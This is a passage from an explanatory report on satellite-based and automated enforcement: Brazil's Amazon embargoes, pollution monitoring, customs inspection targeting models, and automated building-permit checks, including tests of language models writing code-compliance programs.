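In the same figures, the collective embargoes cover about 57,900 hectares, an average of 15 per property, whereas Schmitt's figures for all Amazon embargoes imply an average of 125 hectares. Collective embargoes seem to apply to much smaller clearings, whose owners are less likely to have a lawyer.

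### Fines that few offenders pay

From 2023 to August 2026, Ibama issued 23,000 infraction notices and 10.3 billion reais in fines, and embargoed 20,331 square kilometres, according to a presentation by the Governo Federal (2026). The fines averaged almost 450,000 reais per notice.

Offenders usually pay less than 5 per cent of their fines, Wallace Lopes of the environmental agents' association told Mongabay. Many pay nothing because their cases expire after repeated appeals. Even at 5 per cent, Ibama would collect only about 515 million of the 10.3 billion reais. Lopes has a reason to stress how weak fines are, because he wants to protect the agents' power to impose embargoes. However, embargoes do take effect immediately.

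A bill that a Senate committee approved would let offenders convert fines into conservation work or payments to an environmental fund, with a discount of up to 50 per cent, according to Senado Notícias' *Conversão de multa ambiental em ações de prevenção vai à Câmara* (2026). Even with the full discount, the state would receive 10 per cent of the total value of fines, at least twice the present share, if offenders owing a fifth of that total accepted conversion.

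### Whether the alerts reduced clearing

Inspectors go where clearing is worst, so simply comparing places with more and less enforcement would make enforcement look harmful. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) avoids this problem by using differences in cloud cover. When clouds hide a municipality from DETER, the authorities receive fewer alerts and issue fewer fines there, for reasons unrelated to how much forest people want to clear.

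The researchers first estimate how much cloud cover reduces enforcement, then relate clearing only to the variation in enforcement that clouds explain. If a cloudy year brought a municipality six fines instead of ten, and people there cleared 2 square kilometres more than they otherwise would have, each missing fine would account for 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 square kilometres of extra clearing.

This works only if clouds affect clearing solely through enforcement. Cloudy years are often wet, and wet forest is hard to burn, so the researchers have to account for rain. They conclude that monitoring and enforcement curb clearing. *Command and Control*, an early draft, estimated that clearing from 2007 to 2011 was 75 per cent lower than it would have been without fines, and that the fines did not affect municipalities' farm output. That is a large extrapolation, because clouds weakened enforcement in some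 places but never ended it across the Amazon.

The draft also covers years before Ibama began issuing embargoes from satellite images in 2016. Its result supports using alerts to direct inspectors, but is weaker evidence for embargoes issued without a visit. Fines alone are also unlikely to have had such an effect if offenders rarely paid them. The estimated effect of fines probably includes the effect of everything else that happens when agents arrive, such as the seizure of machinery.

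PRODES recorded 3,335 square kilometres of clearing from August 2025 to July 2026, according to INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026). That is 63 per cent below the 9,001 recorded three years earlier. Jornal de Brasília's *Alertas de desmatamento na amazônia caem ao menor patamar da série histórica* (2026) reports that DETER alerts for the same 12 months covered 2,874 square kilometres, 37 per cent less than the year before.

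ABC News' *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (2026) reports that President Lula restored sanctions based on satellite detection, which the previous government had halted. But his government also spent more on fighting environmental crime and rewarded municipalities that reduced forest loss, so the deforestation totals do not isolate the effect of the remote embargoes. A better test would compare similar clearings just inside and just outside the municipalities where Ibama used collective embargoes.

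### The challenge in Brazil's Congress

A subcommittee of Brazil's Senate held two hearings in 2025 on the collective embargoes and visited farmers in Rondônia. It recommended that Ibama stop imposing embargoes without valid notice and a finding about each person's conduct, and use public notices only in exceptional cases. Ibama replied that thousands of clearings appear every year, and that if it ran a separate procedure for each one, the timber would be gone and the pasture planted before the procedure ended.

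On 20 May 2026, Brazil's lower house passed a bill that would require officials to confirm suspected illegal clearing on the ground before restricting the land's use. Schmitt said the bill could jeopardise around 70 per cent of Ibama's actions in the Amazon, according to Mongabay's *Brazil Congress passes bill to bar use of Amazon deforestation satellite tool* (2026). Despite that headline, the Senate still had to consider the bill. On 18 August it was with a rapporteur in the justice committee, and the environment committee was next, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025* (2025).

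Marina Silva, a former environment minister, compared the bill to requiring a police officer to hand over every radar speeding fine in person. She also pointed to the danger for inspectors, five of whom came under fire in an ambush in March 2025. Her comparison works for detection, since a clearing is at least as easy to detect remotely as a speeding car, but it works less well for the consequences. A Dutch driver can appeal before paying a fine, whereas a farmer may lose access to credit before anyone has heard his side. An agency could keep remote embargoes and partly address this problem by sending each registered owner a message and deciding urgent objections within days.

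The Senate passed a second bill on 2 September 2026 and sent it to the lower house. If the agency does not answer a farmer's request for a settlement within 60 days, the bill would automatically suspend the economic penalties, such as the block on rural credit, according to Senado Notícias' *Vai à Câmara projeto que facilita desembargo de área com infração ambiental* (2026). If the owner behind each of Ibama's 4,000 yearly Amazon embargoes applied, the agency would have to answer about 77 requests a week. The bill would protect farmers when the agency does not reply, but it would also reward illegal clearing whenever Ibama is short of staff.

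### Water permits and livestock farms in the United States

In *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018) predicted which American facilities would fail an inspection under the Clean Water Act. Sending inspectors to the riskiest facilities could have found over seven times as many violations as existing practice. That fell to about twice as many when the researchers gave every facility a minimum chance of inspection and kept to each state's inspection budget. The second figure is more useful because a state agency cannot send its inspectors anywhere in the country. Both figures come from past records, not a field trial.

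American water enforcement relies mainly on the polluters' own measurements. Permit holders sample their waste water and report the results electronically, and software compares them with the permit limits. For common pollutants such as suspended solids, a monthly average at least 1.4 times the limit in two months out of six counts as significant noncompliance. Regulators then decide whether to issue a warning, inspect the site or impose a penalty. The comparison is reliable only if permit holders sample and report honestly, so agencies still need inspections.

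Satellite and aerial images can help find polluters who report nothing. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that nearly 60 per cent of large livestock farms in the United States had no water permit. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) trained a deep-learning image classifier to recognise large poultry farms in North Carolina. It found 15 per cent more farms than environmental groups had found by searching images by hand.

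A federal appeals court held in 2011 that the EPA could not require a livestock farm to apply for a permit unless the farm actually discharged waste into protected waters. A photograph of a barn is therefore not enough to prove a violation, and an inspector needs evidence of the discharge, such as a water sample. Inspectors can still use the model to choose where to look. Federal counts of these farms have continued to rely on information from the states.

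### China's chimney monitors

Large Chinese plants have continuous emission monitors, which measure pollutants in the chimney and send the readings to the authorities. For waste incinerators, a rule that took effect in 2020 allows officials to use these readings as evidence of a violation, and a daily average above the limit is enough. The rule also sets a furnace temperature test that software can apply. If the five-minute average falls below 850 °C more than five times in a day, the plant has failed to take required measures against dioxins. Operators can label periods such as start-up or a breakdown, which prevents some false alarms but also lets them hide violations.

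Plant operators have a reason to falsify monitor readings when regulators use the readings to impose penalties. They can feed clean air to the sensor or change the software's settings, and Chinese courts can treat such falsification as a crime. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) compared monitor readings from coal power plants with satellite measurements after China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide in 2014. The monitors showed a clear drop in sulphur dioxide, but the satellite data did not confirm it in the regions with the strictest new limits, which suggests that some plants reported cuts they had not made. Satellites measure the air around a plant rather than the gas in its chimney, so the comparison can raise doubts about a group of plants but cannot prove that a particular plant falsified its readings.

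Officials have tampered with monitors too. In 2018 a court in Shanxi province convicted 16 people, including the former head of the environment bureau in the city of Linfen, for interfering with air-quality stations about 100 times. Local officials' careers can depend on these stations' readings. Greenstone and colleagues (2022) found that reported levels of coarse dust rose by about 35 per cent when China automated such stations and sent the data straight to the central government. The most likely explanation is that officials had been reporting false figures.

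### Methane from space

Methane absorbs sunlight at particular infrared wavelengths, so a satellite can map a plume from the light that is missing. To estimate the leak rate, analysts add up the extra methane in the plume and divide it by the time the wind takes to carry gas along the plume:

leak rate = extra methane × wind speed ÷ plume length

If a plume 2 kilometres long contains 400 kilograms of extra methane and the wind is 3 metres per second, the emission rate is 0.6 kilograms per second, or about 2.2 tonnes an hour. If the wind estimate is 30 per cent off, the emission rate will be too, so it could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 tonnes an hour. This estimate is good enough to send someone to look for a leak, but a poor basis for a fine that depends on the exact amount.

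The best instruments can detect methane leaks of around 100 kilograms an hour in good conditions, while satellites with a wider view detect only much larger ones. The MethaneSAT satellite stopped responding in June 2025, just over a year after its launch, but others continue to supply data.

Enforcement has developed more slowly. The United Nations Environment Programme sends satellite alerts about methane leaks to governments and companies, and reported in October 2025 that they had responded to only 12 per cent, up from 1 per cent a year earlier. Under an American rule of 2024, approved outside groups would report leaks of at least 100 kilograms an hour to the EPA, and the operator would then have to investigate. In 2025 the agency postponed that programme to January 2027. The EU's methane regulation set August 2026 as the date for the EU's own monitoring tool. Under both laws, an alert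 leads to an investigation but not directly to a penalty.

### Who gets inspected, and on which days

More monitoring does not always reduce pollution by much. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose, and the regulator largely reserved harsh penalties for extreme cases.

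The researchers then used a model to separate the effect of more visits from the effect of losing discretion. They estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Officials knew little about how much most plants emitted, but they made good use of rough information such as a plant's record. Making a large share of visits random can therefore mean that the same number of inspections reduces pollution less. Reliable sensors could help officials choose better while leaving the decision to them.

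Many American air monitors took a sample only once every six days, on dates that the EPA published in advance. Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 and found that particle pollution was about 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The gap was larger when an area risked breaking the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so factories may not have been the only ones responding to the schedule. An agency that cannot afford daily samples could choose the dates at random and keep them secret until the sample is taken.

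## Selecting shipments for customs inspection

Customs officers have a written description of most commercial shipments before opening them. The importer or a broker files a declaration with the product code, weight, value and country of origin, and these entries determine the tax. *DATE* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an importer who declares a television as a computer monitor and pays no duty instead of 8 per cent. Understating the value is more common. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) reports that it makes up 67 per cent of recorded customs fraud in Madagascar.

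### How a declaration gets its channel

More than 100 customs services use ASYCUDA, clearance software from the UN trade body UNCTAD. When a broker registers a declaration, the software routes it to a channel, or lane. Timor-Leste Customs' *Application of Risk Management to Clearance of Goods* (2019) describes four:

| Lane | What customs does |
|---|---|
| Green | Releases the goods without a check |
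| Blue | Releases the goods and may check them on paper afterwards |
| Yellow | Checks the documents before release |
| Red | Checks the documents and the goods |

An officer who finds irregularities in the documents can move a shipment from yellow to red.

A customs service can choose the lane for each shipment by rule, by risk score, at random, or by a combination of these. Suppose it receives 1,000 declarations. Fixed rules, such as one covering all used tyres from a certain country, send 60 to the red lane. The risk score adds the 40 most suspicious of the rest, and the software draws 1 per cent of the remaining 900 at random. Officers then inspect 109 shipments, but only the nine random inspections provide information about the 900 that neither the rules nor the score selected. In Madagascar, a contractor called GasyNet gives each declaration a risk score from 1 to 9 and recommends a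 lane, which the inspector may change.

The World Trade Organization (WTO)'s Trade Facilitation Agreement requires members to use risk management in customs "to the extent possible". Under Article 7.4, reproduced in the WTO's *Measure 7.4*, they must concentrate controls on high-risk shipments, speed up the release of low-risk ones and avoid arbitrary discrimination. The criteria may include the product code, origin, value and the trader's record. Random selection is optional, and the article sets no limit on the share of shipments a country may inspect.

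A country can have a risk system and still check almost everything. At the port of Conakry in Guinea, customs sent 55 per cent of declarations to the red lane and the other 45 per cent to yellow, according to ASYCUDA (2022). The software also picked 94 per cent for further random checks. Guinea then introduced "dynamic selectivity", a module that targets risk profiles automatically. By early 2022 the module was selecting 78 per cent of declarations. Only 10 per cent were not selected at all, up from 4 per cent in the module's first month.

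Published hit rates are scarce, and they depend heavily on how much a country inspects.

| Place | Share checked | Share with recorded fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2013–2017 | Nearly 100% | 3.8% |
| Toamasina, Madagascar, from 2015 | All declarations in the study, on paper or physically | 8% |
| Conakry, Guinea, before the change | 55% physically, 45% on paper | Not given |
| Rich countries, from anecdotal reports | At most 5% | Not given |

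Nigeria's figure is low partly because officers check honest importers along with everyone else. The Madagascar study left out members of a trusted-trader programme, who face few controls, and this probably raised its figure.

### The DATE model

Nigeria inspects nearly all imports, so its records largely avoid the problem of selective labels and are unusually useful for testing a model. Kim and colleagues used 1.9 million import records to build DATE, a neural network that predicts both the probability of fraud and the extra tax an inspection would bring in.

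The inputs taken from the declaration are the importer, broker, customs office, country, product code, quantity, weight, value and declared tax. The researchers added ratios, such as value per kilogram, and flags for importers, brokers, products and countries with bad records. An importer gets a flag if its past fraud rate is in the top tenth.

The model processes a declaration in three stages:

1. A set of 100 decision trees sorts the declaration. Each tree asks up to four questions and ends in a combination of conditions, such as "weight above 100 kg and quantity above 5".
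2. The network represents each combination as 16 numbers and gives it a weight that depends on the importer and the product. A low price per kilogram can thus count for more with phones than with gravel.
3. The network combines the weighted results with what it has learned about the importer and the product, and calculates the two predictions.

Training adjusts the network to make this total as small as possible:

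fraud error + 10 × revenue error + a penalty for large parameters

The fraud error for one shipment is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the true outcome. For a fraudulent shipment, the error is about 0.1 if the model assigned fraud a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it assigned 0.1. The revenue error is the squared difference between predicted and actual extra tax.

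The researchers trained the model on earlier years and tested it on 2017, when 2.24 per cent of shipments were fraudulent. The table shows what officers would have found by inspecting the shipments the model rated most likely to be fraudulent.

| Share inspected | Hit rate | Share of frauds found | Share of extra revenue found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.7% | 41.3% | 45.0% |
| 2% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 67.1% |
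| 5% | 38.8% | 86.5% | 84.4% |
| 10% | 20.2% | 90.3% | 89.0% |

The hit rate falls as officers inspect more shipments, because fewer fraudulent ones are left to find. Even a perfect ranking could achieve a hit rate of only 22.4 per cent when officers inspect a tenth of shipments.

When 1 per cent of shipments are inspected, ranking them by predicted revenue instead raises the revenue share to 49.3 per cent but lowers the hit rate to 82.3 per cent. The paper's abstract reports the 92.7 per cent hit rate together with the 49.3 per cent revenue share, although neither ranking achieved both.

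Simple rules did much worse. Inspecting the most valuable 1 per cent of shipments had a hit rate of 2.8 per cent, hardly better than chance, and choosing importers with the worst records reached 11.4 per cent. Decision trees alone reached 90 per cent, almost as high as DATE, but found only 24.6 per cent of the revenue. At this inspection rate, the neural network therefore helped mainly by finding the more lucrative frauds.

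A fault in the data makes all these results doubtful. Nigerian customs could not extract the values that importers originally declared for fraudulent shipments, so the researchers used the values officers entered after correcting the declarations. The model may have partly learned to detect these corrections, which are absent from new declarations. The researchers tried rescaling the values, but that cannot restore what each importer wrote.

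A live test was planned at two Nigerian ports that handle about 41 per cent of trade flows. Officers would first inspect as usual while analysts compared the results with the model's predictions. Officers would then see the predictions before inspecting, and finally make fewer inspections. Meanwhile, the World Customs Organization announced that it had released the model to its members.

### Keeping some inspections for uncertain shipments

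While piloting DATE, the researchers found that changes in trade patterns could ruin its predictions. A follow-up study, *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020), simulated several years of use in three unnamed African countries that had inspected nearly every shipment. The simulated customs service cut its inspections from 100 to 10 per cent of shipments over several weeks, and retrained the model every week using only the shipments it had inspected.

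One strategy always inspected the shipments with the highest fraud scores. A hybrid strategy chose 90 per cent of its inspections that way and the other 10 per cent, or 1 per cent of all shipments, at random. The researchers measured each strategy's revenue as a share of the maximum possible from the same number of inspections.

| Country | Highest scores only | Hybrid with random choice |
|---|---|---|
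| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | Repeated collapses | Stable |

In countries M and N, the random inspections more than paid for themselves, though the gain was small. In country T, a hybrid strategy eventually brought in about three times as much revenue as inspecting only the shipments with the highest scores. Trade there had changed considerably, and for one group of products a different country became the main source from 2017.

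The number of importers inspected in country T helps explain the difference. Inspecting only the highest-scoring shipments led to 410,949 inspections of just 1,392 importers. Under the hybrid strategy, the 41,100 exploratory inspections alone covered 8,744 importers, and what officers found then improved the model's targeting. One importer had made 59 shipments over two and a half years, eight of them fraudulent, without an inspection. After an exploratory inspection caught a fraud, the model began to flag the importer's later fraudulent shipments.

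The researchers also tested a method that favours exploratory shipments with a fraud probability near 0.5, a high expected revenue and little resemblance to each other. If the model has recently performed badly, a version called gATE switches to random selection, partly because importers may have worked out how to evade it. The best of these methods earned only 1.6 per cent more than the random hybrid in country T, so a customs service can start by choosing exploratory shipments at random.

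The best share of inspections to devote to exploration is harder to determine. In country T, it was 30 per cent at one point. In country N, exploration alone reached only 52 per cent of the possible revenue. This is consistent with *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, which warns that purely random selection finds little when fraud is rare.

The simulation assumes that importers would behave the same after inspections fell from nearly 100 per cent to 10 per cent, but more of them would probably cheat. New kinds of fraud would then be more common and exploration more valuable. The records would also overstate how much revenue a service can protect with few inspections.

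### Corruption in Madagascar

Selecting the right shipments for inspection does little good if inspectors collude with smugglers. Chalendard and colleagues studied such collusion at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, where about 16 inspectors handled declarations from 46 regular brokers. The customs computer system, ASYCUDA, was supposed to assign each new declaration to the active inspector with the fewest pending cases, so that brokers could not choose who checked their goods.

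The researchers looked for pairs of brokers and inspectors who met too often:

excess share = inspector's share of the broker's declarations − inspector's share of all declarations

If an inspector handles 6 per cent of all declarations and a broker files 173 in half a year, random assignment should give the inspector about ten of them. If the inspector gets 30, or 17 per cent, the excess share is 11 percentage points, which random assignment would almost never produce. The researchers simulated random assignment thousands of times, allowing for differences in how fast inspectors work, and flagged inspector-broker pairs whose actual totals exceeded 99 per cent of the simulated ones.

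Flagged pairs handled 10.3 per cent of declarations, while chance should have produced at most about 1 per cent. These declarations had higher tax rates, higher risk scores and unusually low prices, yet inspectors cleared them faster and recorded fraud less often. The researchers observed no bribes, but familiarity, workload and specialisation did not explain the pattern.

Without the scheme, the suspect declarations would have yielded an estimated 26 per cent more tax, and the port's total revenue would have been 3 per cent higher. Two inspectors typically accounted for 55 per cent of the losses in a half-year. They were hard to spot from revenue figures because they received the most valuable declarations under the scheme. Inspectors with more suspect cases collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues.

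In November 2017 the head of customs handed the assignment of inspectors to GasyNet, which randomised it with its own software. Excess pairings almost disappeared, but they returned about four months later because staff in the customs IT department had found a way to switch off GasyNet's notifications of new declarations. The staff withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations (7.2 per cent), which GasyNet could identify by comparing its own list with the list of cleared goods. The declarations that GasyNet did randomise had hardly any excess pairings, which is strong evidence that someone had manipulated the earlier assignments.

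Over the whole period of outside assignment, the estimated loss was still 2.6 per cent of revenue. Customs eventually stopped the manipulation with better IT. Any service that randomises assignment could run the same daily comparison of lists from the start, at very little cost.

Corruption can also bias targeting models. If inspectors clear a favoured broker's undervalued goods without recording fraud, a model trained on their records will rate the broker as low-risk. Random inspections help correct this only if an honest officer carries them out. In a randomised trial in Madagascar, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that giving inspectors better information reduced fraud, but corruption seemed to weaken the effect.

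### Small parcels

Online shopping has multiplied the number of shipments and lowered their average value. About 5.9 billion low-value parcels, or 16 million a day, entered the EU in 2025, according to SGS's *EU Customs Reform* (2026). If officers opened 1 per cent of them and spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 3,100 full-time staff. At €50 an hour, each check would cost about €4.

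Until July 2026, parcels worth up to €150 were free of customs duty. The EU now charges a flat €3 on them until July 2028, when normal duties will apply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026). A €2 handling charge followed on 1 November, as Post & Parcel's *ParcelHero* (2026) reports. Checking a simple parcel would use up most of the €5 collected on it, so inspections make more sense for finding dangerous goods than for recovering duty. Importers still have a reason to undervalue goods, because they owe €24 on goods worth €200 with a 12 per cent duty, but only €3 if they declare them at €140.

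The United States used to exempt shipments worth up to $800 from duty. The number of exempt shipments more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, according to Supply Chain Dive. The government began phasing out the exemption in May 2025 and by December had collected over $1 billion on 246 million shipments, or about $4 each. In June 2026 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) made the suspension indefinite, with one rule for post and another for all other shipments. CBP's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Mail Shipments* (2026) also introduces new data requirements, which should give the agency more information for targeting inspections, although senders who previously owed nothing now have a reason to falsify the data.

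### Cargo systems in the EU and the United States

EU countries share a customs tariff but run their own customs services, which together use more than 111 IT systems. An importer can therefore look for the country with the weakest checks. A reform that took effect in September 2026 creates an EU Customs Authority in Lille, which will set common risk criteria and priorities for controls. The authority is due to start work in 2027 with about 250 staff, while national services continue their own risk analysis, according to the Council of the EU's *Modernising EU customs union*.

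The authority will depend on a shared Customs Data Hub, due to open for online purchases in July 2028 and for other trade by 2031. Companies will not have to use it for all transactions until 2034, according to SGS. For now, a risk model in one country may have no record of an importer's frauds in another.

In 2017 the European Court of Auditors found weaknesses and loopholes in EU customs controls that let importers evade duties, according to *Weaknesses and loopholes in customs controls*. In 2025 it examined simplified customs procedures in five countries, including one that exempts goods from import VAT if they are going on to another member state. The Brussels Times' *Europe* reports that the auditors found serious shortcomings and no guarantee that the goods had moved on. All goods that entered under the simplified procedures between 2021 and 2023, whether or not fraud was involved,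 were worth €260 billion, according to VATupdate's *EU Auditors Warn Simplified Customs Procedures Insufficient to Combat VAT Fraud Effectively* (2025).

Checks on past records can recover money that border inspections miss. An officer who opens a container of solar panels cannot easily tell where the cells were made. The European Commission examined every member state's imports of solar panels declared as Malaysian or Taiwanese, and by the end of 2024 this had brought in €376.8 million in additional duties, according to the Council of the EU.

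In the United States, the Automated Targeting System used by Customs and Border Protection (CBP) compares advance cargo data with rules and intelligence to find high-risk shipments. Officers can then X-ray a container or open it. It is hard to judge how well this targeting works. In September 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that CBP had not clearly defined "high-risk" in its inspection-rate target for scanning equipment. CBP also had a target of inspecting 100 per cent of the cargo it selects, but had not defined what that meant or reported results for either target. Meeting the second target would show only that officers had inspected the cargo the system selected.

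Both systems also reduce checks on trusted companies. Members of CBP's security partnership, CTPAT, carried over 51 per cent of American imports by value in the 2023 fiscal year, according to GAO. They can receive less scrutiny if they meet security standards, but GAO found that CBP had no clear criteria for how to respond when a member is involved in a security incident. The EU reform goes further and will let the most reliable "trust and check" traders release goods without customs actively intervening, according to EU4Armenia. A few random inspections of these companies would show whether they still deserve fewer checks.

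## Automated building permits and other licences

Applicants for building permits, like importers, supply the data on which the authority decides. But the building does not exist yet, so the authority cannot inspect it as it could a shipment. Software can check the design against the building code if someone has turned the code into tests.

### Turning a clause into a test

Suppose a code requires escape corridors to be at least 1.2 metres wide. A program can check this on a digital building model, in which every wall, door and room is an object with a shape, a type and other recorded properties. The program has to:

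1. find every space that the designer labelled as a corridor;
2. keep those that lead to a fire exit;
3. measure each one at its narrowest point;
4. compare the result with 1.2 metres.

If a corridor is 1.25 metres from wall to wall and a handrail sticks out by 10 centimetres, the measured width depends on whether the handrail counts. An official can settle this when a case comes up, but a programmer needs the answer beforehand. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes the same kind of ambiguity in a rule on parking spaces.

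The program also needs more possible answers than yes and no. Anand and colleagues use five, which the table applies to invented corridors.

| Corridor | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.35 m wide | Pass |
| 1.10 m wide | Fail |
| One wall missing from the model | Alert: the designer must complete the model |
| Irregular shape with no clear width | Manual check |
| Exempt from the rule | Not applicable |

A setback rule, which sets a minimum distance between a building and the plot boundary, works the same way. Once someone has decided whether a balcony or an overhanging roof counts, the program calculates the shortest distance from the outer wall to the boundary.

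A clause that requires "adequate" daylight is harder for software to check. Lawmakers can replace it with a number, such as window glass equal to 8 per cent of the floor area. This is easy to test, but a large enough window facing a brick wall two metres away would pass. A clause that requires a house to be "in keeping with" its street has no good numerical substitute. A program could compare the house's height and roof angle with those of its neighbours, but a house can match on both and still look out of place. Software should refer such clauses to a person. CHEK, an EU project on digital permits, allows a third result, "Discussable", alongside pass and fail, according to buildingSMART International, which maintains a standard format for building models.

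### From the model to the signature

In the CHEK process, applicants first test their design with the same rule-checking software that the municipality uses. They then submit the model in IFC, the standard format. Software checks that the file is valid and contains the required data, and staff look at the model. The software then applies the rules and reports the results. Finally, the municipality gives its approval digitally.

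Estonia has a national system for automated building permit checks. *From Documents to Digital Public Infrastructure*, a presentation by Tallinn's head of digital construction (Raitviir, 2026), lists 47 automated checks on matters such as fire safety and accessibility. The simplest checks read a property such as a room's height. Some trace the connections between rooms, doors and lifts to determine whether people can reach each flat by lift. Others divide the building into small cubes to find obstructions above the stairs.

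Missing data is the usual reason these checks miss an error, and Raitviir considers a missed error much more dangerous than a false alarm. (He calls a missed error a "false positive", a term that in camera enforcement means a compliant driver wrongly flagged.) If the designer forgets to label a corridor, the program never measures it, and the report shows no error. A report should therefore also list what the program found, so that a reviewer who counts 11 corridors in the design but only 10 in the report can look for the missing one.

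The Estonian system went live in 2024 and covers all 78 municipalities, but by May 2026 it had produced only four permits, with about five more in progress. Officials still make every decision. Applicants were already used to filing online because Estonia's ordinary permit process had been fully digital since 2016. Raitviir mentions laws that people interpret differently and design software that doesn't export all the necessary data, but he considers getting people to change how they work the biggest challenge.

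### Hand-written checks and language models

Programmers have traditionally written each check by hand. This works well for clear rules, but each program covers only a few clauses and needs the data in a particular form. Vendors often keep their source code secret, so an authority cannot see how they interpreted its rules. Language models could write the checking programs or read the building code and drawings directly.

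Anand and colleagues tested the first approach on ten real requirements. For each one, experts wrote out the logic in plain language and labelled the relevant parts of two building models with the correct results. One copy of a language model planned the check, another wrote the program, and a third ran it on the first building and reported mistakes. The writing and testing continued for up to 30 rounds. The researchers then tried the program on the second building and calculated a score:

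parts that the expert and the program labelled the same ÷ parts that either of them labelled

Suppose an expert labels 20 corridors. The program labels 18 of them, 17 correctly, and also labels two storerooms by mistake. The score is 17 ÷ 22, or 77 per cent.

The four language models scored 47 per cent on average when they wrote the program without testing it on a building, and 85 per cent with the full method. The best model scored about 98 per cent and cost less than $5 per requirement. These scores may be too optimistic, because the researchers counted the best version of the program from each run, and an authority checking a new building would not know which version that was. Even at 98 per cent, about 20 results in 1,000 would be wrong or missing. But an expert can read the finished program and correct it once, and it then checks every application in the same way.

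Models that interpret the rules or drawings directly have done worse. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) compared 12 models on Hong Kong's fire code, using questions modelled on a professional exam. The proprietary models got 80 to 90 per cent of multiple-choice questions right. On open questions, which are closer to what a plan checker does, experts rated the models' answers 50 to 70 per cent accurate and found major problems in most of them.

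Models can also misread drawings. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models counted objects on 120 floor plans. The most accurate model overall counted the bedrooms correctly on 89 per cent of the plans but the doors on only 39 per cent. Bedrooms usually have a written label, which models read well, while doors are shown only as symbols. The model's door counts were off by an average of 15 per cent, but even a small error matters if the missed door is a fire exit. Developers have since released stronger models, which may count better.

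Seattle DJC's *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* reports that a new permit tool was 87 per cent accurate in finding missing documents and 92 per cent accurate in judging whether designs complied. An authority would need to know how the 8 per cent of compliance judgments that were wrong divides between missed violations and false alarms, because a false alarm takes up some staff time, while a missed violation may end up in a finished building.

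### Who approves the plans

Of the four permit systems in the table, only SolarAPP+, an American system for rooftop solar panels, issues permits without an official's decision.

| System | What software does | Who approves | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORENET X, Singapore | Checks the building model | Every agency involved | New projects, in phases from 2025 |
| Estonia's model-based permits | Runs 47 checks | Officials | Four permits by May 2026 |
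| Los Angeles plan check | Checks plans before the application | City or county staff | Homes rebuilt after the 2025 fires |
| SolarAPP+, United States | Checks the design and issues the permit | Software, for standard designs | 37,393 permits in 2024 |

Eight agencies regulate building in Singapore, and CORENET X's *About the New Submission Process* explains that a project used to need more than 20 separate approvals. The new system combines them into three stages. The project team submits one shared model at each stage, and the system includes an automated model checker, according to the Building and Construction Authority (BCA). A project passes a stage only when all the agencies have approved it (BCA, 2023). Much of the time saved will probably come from making the agencies work from the same model, which would help even without automated checks.

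California gave Los Angeles City and County free plan-checking software after the fires of January 2025, according to Cal OES's *Governor Newsom announces launch of new AI tool*. Owners upload their drawings to the software, made by the Australian company Archistar, and attach its report to their permit application. If an owner wants to rebuild much the same house, the software checks that the new footprint and height are no more than 10 per cent above the old ones.

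LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026) lists what Archistar's software does not check, including structural calculations, plumbing and electrical plans. The presentation also includes Archistar's claim that its product can cut permit times from 12 months to an instant. That would require the software to approve permits by itself, which Los Angeles does not allow. According to the presentation, the city, too, uses the software's report only as a check before the application.

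LA County warns applicants that even the report can take up to ten business days. One likely reason is that Archistar's staff review every plan, according to Gordon (2025) on the company's website. People therefore check each design before and after the owner applies, which makes it hard to tell how accurate the software is by itself.

A contractor enters the specifications of a solar installation into SolarAPP+, which compares them with the code. It approves standard designs at once, returns errors for correction and leaves unusual projects to the ordinary process, as UL's *How does SolarAPP+ assist with inspection and plan review?* explains. It also produces a checklist for the inspection after installation.

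*SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)* reports that 18,906 permits were submitted through the platform in 2023. The number roughly doubled to 37,393 in 2024. *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026), from NLR, the US energy laboratory formerly called NREL, estimates that the platform saved local staff 18,400 hours in 2024, or about half an hour per permit. The typical project passed its inspection 12 business days sooner than one with an ordinary permit. NLR estimates that the platform avoided just over 100,000 business days of delay in total, or only about three per permit. The 12-day and three-day figures probably measure different things, since the first also includes the wait for the inspection.

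Automated approval does not seem to have made installations worse. In seven places with 2021 data, SolarAPP+ projects failed 17 per cent of inspections and ordinary projects failed 27 per cent, though NREL did not consider the difference significant. The next year, SolarAPP+ projects failed about 29 per cent less often, according to NREL. Automated approval may not be the reason for the lower failure rates, since the software accepts only standard designs and more careful installers may be keener to use it. A fairer comparison would be between standard designs by the same installers under both procedures.

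### Drone flights approved within seconds

American drone pilots need permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly in controlled airspace, which is mostly around airports. FAA staff used to handle each request, which the agency says could take weeks. Since 2017, a system called LAANC has approved many requests automatically.

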